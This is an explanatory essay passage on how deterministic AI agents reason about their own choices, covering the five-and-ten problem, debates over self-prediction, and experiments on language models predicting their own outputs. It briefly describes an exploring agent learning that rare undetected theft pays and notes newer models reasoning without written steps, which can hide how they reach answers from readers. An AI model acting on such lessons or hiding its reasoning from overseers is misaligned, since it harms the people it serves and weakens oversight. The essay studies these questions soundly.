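If the agent is certain that it won't take the bill, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Agents that use logical induction can avoid dividing by zero as long as they remain uncertain about their actions.

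But uncertainty alone doesn't make the comparison sensible. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95 per cent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the better option only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. If it takes that option, it must be damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the better option looks worse to it.

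Another approach is to make the agent try every action occasionally, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. If the agent meets the two bills 1,000 times and picks at random in 1 per cent of the rounds, it will randomly pick each bill about five times, which is enough to learn what each is worth.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. This is hard to guarantee for a deterministic AI with its own source code, which can calculate its pseudorandom numbers in advance. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent could take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This is the chicken rule again, used here to keep the agent uncertain about itself.

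An agent that explores can also learn the wrong lesson. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, unpredictable theft. The agent might then learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though an agent that routinely stole wouldn't get the job.

A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed using rare random actions only in the agent's reasoning. Slepnev replied that the result depends on whether the agent's copies make the same random choices. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem might normally take both boxes but choose at random 1 per cent of the time, taking one box in half of those cases.

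If the predictor's copy picks at random independently of the agent, the second box is full 0.5 per cent of the time, so taking only that box seems to be worth $5,000 on average and taking both seems to be worth $6,000. If the copy always makes the same random choice as the agent, taking only the second box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000. But to assume this, the agent's designer has to know where the copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out itself.

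### Treating the output as unknown

The simplest way to avoid spurious proofs is for the agent to ignore its own code when it compares actions. It can replace each call to `agent()` in the world program with a fixed value and run the modified program. With 5 in place of the call, the world returns 5, and with 10 it returns 10. The agent never reasons about what its own code will do, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

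This works if the agent can find every place where the world depends on its choice, but it could miss a copy of itself written in another programming language. Soares and Fallenstein show the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. Suppose one agent treats its own action as open and the other's as fixed, with a probability p of cooperation. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. A proof-based agent can work out from the code that the two actions must match, so it cooperates and gets 2.

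Many decision theorists think defecting is rational even against an exact copy, because neither player's action causes the other's. They therefore don't consider defection a fault in the method.

In a more elaborate version, the agent imagines a copy of itself that is identical except that its choice in the present decision is fixed. It then proves what would happen to that copy. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but it can go wrong with opponents that read source code. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with agents that cooperate because the opponent cooperates. It would defect against any agent whose choice is fixed, so it defects against every imagined copy, and the agent therefore defects too. A defender of the method replies that opponents shouldn't distinguish between a fixed choice and one that an agent makes by reasoning. That may be reasonable, but the agent can't make its opponents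 comply.

### Supposing that the code is different

An agent could also let its beliefs about its own code depend on its policy. When it considers taking $10, it supposes that it is a program that takes $10. If its actual code would take $5, it concludes that the programmers wrote different code in the imagined case. This supposition involves no contradiction, so nothing absurd follows from it and the agent doesn't need a chicken rule.

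A world where the agent has different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs might be most common in worlds where right usually pays 100. The agent would then go right because of payoffs that its own world doesn't offer.

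Defenders of this approach reply that it is easier to imagine an agent that has other goals, or isn't trying to maximise anything, than a perfect maximiser that calculates correctly and still picks the smaller payoff. They accept that they don't yet have a complete theory. Critics doubt that such an agent could learn even the simple lesson that left has the larger payoff.

### A different kind of "if"

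All these repairs are meant to compensate for an "if" that makes a statement automatically true when its first half is false. The standard philosophical theory of "if it were the case" doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes every such statement true when its first half is impossible, and it is impossible for a known deterministic program to return any output other than its actual one.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, challenges the standard theory with examples from the study of computation. The validity problem is to decide whether a given logical formula is true under every interpretation, and no program can solve it in general. Jenny accepts that if a program could solve it, a program could also solve the halting problem, but rejects as false the claim that a program could then also determine every truth of arithmetic. Both conditionals start from the same impossibility,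 so there must be a way to reason from an impossibility without everything following from it.

In *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, Więckowski (2025) develops proof rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions. The rules take account of whether each assumption is factual. Nobody has yet turned them into a decision procedure for an agent that has its own source code.

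*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. The agents in *Understanding Trust* maximise expected payoff instead, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such agents can trust their future selves without a proof, but they still need a sensible estimate of what an action would lead to when they are almost certain not to take it.

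## Whether an agent can predict a choice while still making it

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving in advance which action it will take. Some philosophers think an agent needs no such rule, because nobody can predict a choice while still making it. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that people who are making up their minds must be uncertain what they will do, and that they become certain by deciding. On this view, someone who claims to know from evidence what they will do has either decided already or doesn't think the matter is up to them.

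Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi later defended a stronger claim, that someone who is deciding can't rationally assign even a probability to each option. A diner choosing between red and white wine can't rationally think she is 70 per cent likely to choose red, or even 50 per cent. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. The claim applies only to the person choosing, and only during the choice, so the waiter can assign a probability to her choosing red, and she could have done so herself that morning. If Spohn and Levi are right, an AI has a gap in its self-knowledge whenever it deliberates, however well it knows its own code.

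### Bets on one's own choice

Philosophers often measure people's probabilities by the prices they would pay for bets, much like the share prices in logical induction. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for bets on one's own acts, because whether a person takes such a bet depends only on the gain, not on the odds.

For example, a diner would pay $3 more for white wine than for red, and someone offers them a ticket that pays $10 if they order red. They can buy the ticket, order red and collect the money, so the ticket is worth buying at any price below $7. For the same reason, they would pay up to $17 for a ticket that pays $20, but only $1 for one that pays $4. The three prices would imply probabilities of 70, 85 and 25 per cent that the diner orders red. They differ because each price is the payout minus the $3 preference, so they don't measure how likely the diner thinks they are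 to order red.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) find the same problem in Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, which defines degrees of belief by choices between gambles. A bet on a choice that someone is making now adds a fixed reward to one of the options. Ramsey thought that people don't try to discover their present choice, since they have the power to make it one thing or the other. He thought they could predict their later choices. Someone starting a diet can ask whether they will keep it up, but only by thinking of their future self as if it were somebody else.

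The critics reply that betting is a poor measure of probability in these cases. Rabinowicz argues in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that a bet can change the probability of the event it is about. This weakens the connection between probabilities and bets, but the probabilities can still exist. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek says he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying.

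This is a good reply, and even better for a program than for a person. If an AI stores a probability for each of its options, its developers can read those probabilities from its memory without offering it bets. But Spohn could still ask what the probabilities are for.

### Whether the probabilities have any use

Spohn also argues that a decision-maker has no use for the probabilities of its own acts. Suppose a version of the umbrella agent compares consequences instead of applying a threshold. It loses 1 point for carrying the umbrella and 10 for getting wet. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, it loses 3 points on average by leaving the umbrella at home, so it takes the umbrella. The calculation does not use the probability that the agent will take the umbrella.

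The philosopher James Joyce rejects Spohn's conclusion but accepts this point. He says it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. In his view, probabilities for acts help explain how deliberation leads to action, even though they don't justify the action.

Hájek describes theories in which an agent uses these probabilities to reach a decision. In a model by Brian Skyrms, an agent starts with a probability for each option and uses them to calculate how well it expects to do on average. It then raises the probability of any option that is better than this average, and repeats the process until one option is almost certain.

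The guard robot, with its 10 points for the north gate, 7 for the south and 5 for surprise, shows why an agent might need to reason like this. Suppose the burglars can read the robot's current probability of going north, and expect it there with the same probability. The value of each gate then depends on that number:

| Robot's probability of going north | Average points for north | Average points for south |
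|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 11.5 |

The robot raises the probability if it is below 0.8 and lowers it if it is above, so the probability settles at 0.8. The robot can't work out what either gate is worth without a probability for its own choice. Spohn's premise therefore holds for the umbrella but not for every decision. The robot also must not be able to calculate how it will break the tie. If it could, the probability would be 0 or 1, and the two gates would no longer be equally good.

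### Levi's argument from rational choice

Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers Rabinowicz's criticisms. His main argument, which Hájek sets out in detail, starts from the idea that principles of rational choice should rule out some of the options available to an agent. Levi thinks they can't do this if the agent predicts itself:

1. An agent that assigns probabilities to its options must be certain that it will choose rationally.
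2. So it is certain that it won't take any option that the principles rule out.
3. An option is available to an agent only if the agent isn't certain that it won't take it.
4. So the principles rule out only options that weren't available anyway.

Hájek objects to both steps. On the first, he argues that rational agents can doubt their own rationality, and that their evidence may even require them to. On the second, he argues that someone who is certain that they will choose rationally may not know yet which choice is rational, and may be deliberating to find out. Similarly, a program might prove from its code that it always takes the action with the highest payoff, but still need an hour to calculate the payoffs. Hájek cites Robert Stalnaker's observation that an agent who already knew everything that followed from its beliefs would not need to deliberate.

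Hájek objects to the third step, arguing that people can be certain they won't do something and still be able to do it. For example, a diner who is certain she will order red wine can still order white. But it is less obvious what a deterministic program "can" do besides what its code, memory and input make it do.

### What "could" means when the choice is fixed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explains the word "could" in *Possibility and Could-ness* by describing a simple planning program. The program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and labels each state it has found a way to reach "reachable". If it can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable without driving anywhere. It begins with its own basic actions labeled reachable, because otherwise it would have nothing to build plans from.

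Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain does something similar, and that the feeling of being able to do something is how this label feels from the inside. "I could jump off that cliff" means that the speaker would go over the edge if they chose to, which can be true even if it is physically impossible for their brain to make that choice. A deterministic program can likewise have several options even though physics allows only one outcome, because "option" describes how the program searches.

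He also says that such a program can't know which option it will take until it has finished running. This is true if it can only find out by comparing the options, but some programs have another way. For example, the agent that looks for the best payoff first can sometimes prove in advance that it will take the $10 bill.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) defines what an agent can do in a way that also fits deterministic agents. An agent can do something if there is a decision that would bring it about, and if the agent would make that decision given different beliefs or desires. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they want, but a hiker at a junction can go either left or right, because which way they go depends on what they believe and want. Schwarz points out that AI researchers routinely apply decision theory to agents whose actions they could predict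 from the agents' design and inputs.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, put the idea into formulas. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two parts. The first works out Result(a, s), the situation that would follow if the agent did a in situation s. This part covers every action and leaves open which one the agent will take. The second part picks one:

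Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. Action A₁ would leave him with $2 million and A₂ with $1 million. Under the first part of the theory, he can take either action, and the second part implies that he will take A₁. John could truthfully say of A₂, "I can, but I won't", a phrase from an earlier McCarthy paper (2000).

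By McCarthy's definition, whether a program has a choice depends on how it works as well as on what it does. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing the results of its moves has this simple kind of free will, but a program that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. The original umbrella agent is like the second program, since it goes straight from a sensor reading to an action. It never deliberates, so its success at predicting itself is no evidence against Levi. The version that weighs the cost of carrying the umbrella against the risk of rain is a fairer test.

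Greedy John also shows what is wrong with Levi's third step. John may be certain that he will take A₁, but he still needs A₂ on his list, because he has a reason to take A₁ only if it is better than the alternative.

### Gaps in an agent's beliefs

Hájek also argues that Levi's thesis has strange consequences. All afternoon, a diner might think there is a 50 per cent chance that they will order red wine. At seven o'clock, when they start to choose, they would no longer have any probability for it, and they would have one again once they had chosen. By the usual rules, people should change their probabilities only when they get new evidence, and starting to choose doesn't give the diner new evidence about what they will order.

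The gap also spreads to other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. And if he has a twin who he believes will choose as he does, he can't have a probability for the twin's choice. This would be a serious problem for an AI. If its developers ran a thousand copies of it on the same input, no copy could, while deciding, have a probability for what the others would do.

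Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that anyone who takes time to think has gaps like this. (DARC is Hájek's name for the thesis, short for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, the detective Marple is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it. She then finds an important clue and spends the afternoon thinking about it. During that time, her 75 per cent is out of date and she has nothing to replace it with. If she thinks a guilty butler would kill again, her opinion about whether he will kill again is suspended too.

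The example shows that such gaps can be harmless, but not that they are unavoidable. If the police had to know at once whether to guard the house, Marple could give them a rough number. Liu and Price accept that she might keep the old figure in mind while she thinks. They say the disagreement is then partly about whether to call that figure a probability she holds.

### Becoming certain by evidence or by decision

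Liu and Price think the thesis has a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. They imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest whether they will have toast today and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The first answer is an order, so the owner can charge for the toast, while the second is only a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks, "Will you have toast today, and do you expect to order toast today?"

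The guest can't easily treat the second half as a separate question, because they would normally answer both halves by considering whether they want toast, without reviewing what they chose at past breakfasts. Moran calls this feature of first-person thought "transparency". It applies to beliefs too. People who want to know whether they believe it is raining usually just consider whether it is raining.

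An agent can become certain of what it will do either by inferring it from evidence, as an observer would, or by deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that people who make a decision also form a view of their future, but they base it on their reasons for acting. It gives the example of a student who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls the student's thoughts. The scientists say they will send the student for a walk at lunchtime. The student believes them and predicts the walk, but hasn't decided to take one.

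The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the umbrella agent that weighs consequences has taken its umbrella on 480 of the last 500 days. Based on that record, there is a 96 per cent chance that it will take the umbrella today. But if today's forecast is dry, comparing the consequences will lead it to leave the umbrella at home. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about how likely it is to take the action it is now considering, but only if its decision alone determines whether the action happens.

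Joyce's reason is that beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. David Velleman calls the resulting freedom to believe either way "epistemic freedom". In Joyce's model, an agent becomes more confident that it will decide on an action as the action looks better, and it has decided once it is certain. Ramsey would have called this growing confidence an intention, and would have said that the agent could have a belief only after the intention had formed. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because both deny that a forecast should guide the choice.

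They are right that much of the dispute is about words, but Hájek and Levi also disagree about whether an agent can use ordinary evidence to estimate its choice while making it. Hájek thinks it can, and that some of this evidence may be available only to the agent, such as a slight inclination towards the red wine.

### A question that any answer gets right

Ismael's oracle can't correctly answer whether the word about to appear on its screen is "no". Ismael also considers an open-ended question: "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever the oracle displays is correct, so every possible answer is a fixed point. If it displays "umbrella", for example, the answer is "umbrella".

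The oracle therefore doesn't need any evidence to answer correctly. Since either answer would be correct, it can choose one for its effects. Suppose a programmer connects the screen to a robot that picks up an umbrella if the screen shows "umbrella" and leaves it if the screen shows "no umbrella". Either answer would correctly describe what the robot does, but on a wet day only "umbrella" keeps the robot dry. If the oracle displays "umbrella" for that reason, its answer is a prediction because it correctly describes a future event, and also a choice because the oracle selected the event it preferred and caused it to happen.

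Ismael thinks human decisions work the same way. People always decide to do what they decide to do, so no answer to "What will I decide?" can turn out to be false. They can't find the answer by waiting, because there will be no decision to observe until they make one.

An agent needs preferences to choose between actions, because if it wanted only to predict itself correctly, it could settle on any action and then take it. Something similar happens in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent makes its proof's conclusion true by acting on it, which costs it $5.

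A decision also doesn't guarantee that the action will follow. Ismael says her decision to raise her right hand a second from now almost settles whether she will, but her decisions about how much to exercise this month are less reliable. She suggests that agents treat a decision as new information and use ordinary evidence to estimate whether they will carry it out. If a delivery robot decides to take a parcel upstairs and its motors fail on 2 per cent of such trips, the robot should be 98 per cent confident that the parcel will get there.

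She also rejects Lloyd's explanation that people can't predict their decisions because there is no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to decide. Even with a quicker way, people could use the prediction as an input to the decision and do something else.

### Free prediction and free rebellion

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell examines an agent that uses its freedom in this way. In her example, researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy. One test subject, Bob, reacts to any prediction he sees as the abrupt agent does, and takes an action only if the machine gives it a probability below 50 per cent. The researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do after he sees its prediction.

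Askell shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

- Prediction: some process f correctly predicts the outcome of every process.
- Rebellion: some process g, if given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone can run g with f's prediction as its input.

If the combined process runs, either f's prediction is wrong or g does what f predicted. People usually respond to such puzzles by giving up one of the first two assumptions. They give up Prediction in response to the halting theorem, and Rebellion in response to the puzzle about a time traveller who sets out to kill their own grandfather, since the traveller must somehow fail. Few people give up Co-implementation, because there is usually no independent reason why the two processes couldn't be combined.

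For programs, Prediction is the right one to give up, because contrary programs are easy to write and can include the code for f. Askell also leans towards this answer and doesn't find it very worrying, because predictions fail only when they affect what they predict.

She notes that Rebellion is easier to deny if Bob is predicting himself. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, he can never rebel against it. But by then he has already made his decision, so he is only reporting it.

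Unlike Levi, Askell concludes that agents can predict some of their choices while deliberating, and that there are also limits on what other people can predict. She also disagrees with Joyce, because she thinks the likelihood of an action can sometimes be a reason for or against it. For example, if Bob enjoys defying predictions, he has a good reason to take them into account.

### A limit on knowledge or a rule for reasoning

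Liu and Price describe two imaginary creatures that make decisions at random. One tosses a small coin inside itself and can think about the odds while the coin is in the air. The other unplugs its own processor and tosses that, so it can't think until the processor lands. If people are like the second creature, they can't predict a choice while making it, but only because of how their brains work. Programmers can build an AI like the first creature, with one process that chooses and another that predicts.

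Suppose such an AI has to choose between a northern and a southern delivery route, and comparing them takes a minute. A second process on a faster computer simulates the comparison and finds after one second that the AI will choose the northern route. It stores this result where the choosing process can't read it. For the next 59 seconds, the AI contains a correct prediction of a choice it is still making. If the thesis is about what a whole system can know, this AI is a counterexample.

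Liu and Price discuss a similar case, in which a phone in someone's pocket predicts what that person will order for breakfast. They think Moran would reply that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. By that standard, the AI's predicting process isn't part of the agent either. This reply saves the thesis only by narrowing what counts as the agent.

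If the choosing process can read the prediction, it should consider where the prediction came from before using it. If the second process carried out the full comparison, it has already weighed the reasons, so the AI can take the northern route at once and save 59 seconds. But if the prediction came from records showing that the AI took the northern route on 90 per cent of past trips, following it would only repeat a habit, even on a day when a bridge on that route was closed. If other drivers can see the prediction and avoid the northern route because of it, the AI should also account for the change in traffic.

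The thesis is therefore more convincing as a rule for reasoning than as a limit on knowledge. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes it as the view that people deciding what to do shouldn't take into account evidence about what they are likely to do.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the usual arguments don't justify a complete ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, even if the ban is only a rule for reasoning. For example, someone might offer the delivery AI a month-long job when its records show that it usually abandons such jobs after a week. Those records matter because accepting the job today doesn't settle what the AI will choose next week. But the paper also holds that what an ideally rational and strong-willed agent would do matters too, so the AI's poor record isn't the only thing to consider when it decides whether to accept.

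## Experiments on language models predicting their own behaviour

Researchers have measured how well language models predict their own answers. These models are real programs, unlike the invented umbrella agent and delivery AI, and they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What the results mean for a deterministic agent depends first on whether a running language model is deterministic.

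### Temperature, rounding and other people's requests

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks lower-scoring tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87 per cent. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

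*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a language model's random token picks come from a pseudorandom number generator, so they repeat if the programmer fixes the generator's seed. Even at temperature 0, where the model makes no random picks, the same prompt often gets different answers in practice.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1230. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

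The order varies because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many people assumed that the order varies because the processor's cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is mostly wrong. Its test program multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical results every time.

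The server as a whole is still deterministic, because it returns the same answers when given exactly the same requests. But each user doesn't know what everyone else is asking, which is one of the inputs.

To measure how much this matters, the lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A guess at the full text of an answer would have been right at most 7.8 per cent of the time, but a guess of "Queens" would have been right 99.2 per cent of the time.

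Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature 0 they change the output only when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ greatly, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of GPU. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

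The number format also affects how stable a model's results are. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests four models on mathematics and programming problems in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The results were 5 to 11 times as unstable in BF16, which keeps fewer significant digits.

Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that the method suits real services badly, because a single request that needs a repeatable answer forces its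 whole batch through the slower code. In its test, this cut the server's output by 56 per cent.

An AI's developers can predict its exact answer by running a copy with the same memory and input, but only if the copy also does the arithmetic in the same order.

### What counts as a model's source code

The umbrella agent's programmer chose its threshold of 40 and wrote it into the code. Suppose the programmer had used this code instead:

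```
score = a * reading + b
action = "umbrella" if score > 0 else "no umbrella"
```

This text does not determine the agent's policy. If a is 0.5 and b is −20, the agent takes the umbrella when the reading is above 40. If b is −30, the threshold is 60. In machine learning, a training program sets a and b by starting with arbitrary values and adjusting them slightly after each mistake.

A language model is the same kind of system, but much larger. Its program may be only a few hundred lines long, but it uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, and a complete description of the model needs both. Anyone who has both can run the model exactly, subject only to the practical obstacles above. Reading the weights is much harder than running them, because a person can quickly work out the threshold from two weights but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading 70 billion.

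Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers do. A forum post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes an early paper that compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The computer scientist David Bau says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that researchers can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes, whereas studying a handful of neurons in an animal can take five years. He finds making sense of the signals much harder than getting them.

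For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mainly tried to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss how it reached an answer. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

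Partial readings are improving, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by the company Goodfire that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative direction) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Mowshowitz thinks the work is good but doesn't mean interpretability is nearly solved. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

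Even a complete list of what every neuron does would leave logical uncertainty about what the model will write.

Language models normally take text as input and are not given their own weights to read. Even if a model with 70 billion weights had room in its input for a million numbers, it could read only one weight in 70,000 at a time. So when a model makes a correct statement about its own behaviour, it hasn't worked this out from its code. It may have learned the fact in training or inferred it from how such models usually behave, or the statement may draw on the same internal processes that produce the behaviour. Researchers call this last possibility privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by outward signs.

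### Training models to predict themselves

Most later work responds to an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and recorded its answer at temperature 0. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what some property of its answer would be if it were given that prompt. For example, the prompt might be to continue a series of animals or numbers, and the question might be what the second letter of the answer would be, or whether the number would be even.

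Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their answer rather than the whole answer, because a model asked for the whole answer can ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply answer the prompt. That would run the program without testing whether the model can predict its output. They also didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new types of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

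That could just mean the model had learned patterns from the examples. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the patterns were all that mattered, the second model should have done equally well.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
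| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The advantage was under one percentage point for GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model.

In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing its old behaviour.

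Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first produce "Fuji" in one of its middle layers and then pick out the "u" in a later one. The researchers didn't look inside the networks to check, but the models' failures fit this explanation. The models couldn't beat the baseline at predicting properties of long outputs, such as the length of a response, the name of a story's main character or the sentiment of a film review. To find the main character's name by simulation, a model would have to compose much of the story within the few steps it takes to produce one word.

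The advantage also disappeared on a question about character. The researchers trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer if asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Both had learned something about Llama's behaviour, but Llama predicted itself no better than GPT-4o did.

### How a score of 49 per cent relates to the theorems

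The halting theorem does not explain GPT-4o's score of 49.4 per cent. The networks in this test do a fixed amount of computing for each token and their answers are short, so they cannot run forever. An outside predictor could score 100 per cent by running a copy of the model on the same prompt, with the order of the arithmetic fixed, and looking at the second letter of its answer.

The model also can't see its prediction when it gives its real answer, because the prediction was made in a separate conversation that it doesn't remember. So it can't react to the prediction, as a contrary device does by doing the opposite of what was predicted.

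The computation needed for self-simulation is a more plausible obstacle. A network has a fixed number of layers, and if it computes its answer only in the last few, no layers remain to work out the answer's second letter. A model allowed to write down its reasoning would not have this limit, because it could write out the answer and then read off the letter. It would be right nearly every time, but it would be carrying out the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

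These experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the impossibility proofs, which concern predictors that must be right in every case. They can show how well an actual network predicts its own behaviour without studying its code. An AI that could analyse its own weights might do far better or hardly better at all, and experiments of this kind can't determine which.

### Privileged access or family resemblance

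Binder and colleagues reported that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Critics think similarity is enough to explain this, since a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the critics found that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself once they took similarity into account. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, and thinks they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of their own processing.

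The criticism matters a great deal for claims about introspection, but less for self-prediction. A model that predicts its answers well because it is its own closest match is still predicting them, just as an identical copy could predict them well without any insight into how it works.

Several later experiments found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how a model's answers would change if the prompt were different. Each model was trained on claims about itself and, separately, on the same kind of claims about the other. Training made their judgements much more accurate, even on new types of prompt. But each model judged claims about the other as accurately as the other judged claims about itself, so what they learned was available from the examples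 alone.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent benefit when a model explained its own behaviour instead of another model's. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tried every pairing of five predictor models with five target models. The predictor had to say whether the target's answer to a question was correct, and models weren't consistently better at judging their own answers.

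It isn't clear why Binder and colleagues got a different result. Size may be part of the reason, since their successful models were much larger than Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their weakest model showed almost no advantage. The tasks also differed. A network might well compute a single letter of a one-word answer internally on the way to its prediction, but to predict the effect of a change in wording, it has to compare two answers.

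In other tests, researchers ask models about their present state instead of their future answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

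Researchers also disagree about what models' reports of their own temperature show. Comşa and Shanahan found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature setting was high or low. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that has been told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which suggests that it guesses from the style of the text, as a reader could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models are no better at identifying their own temperature than other models' temperatures.

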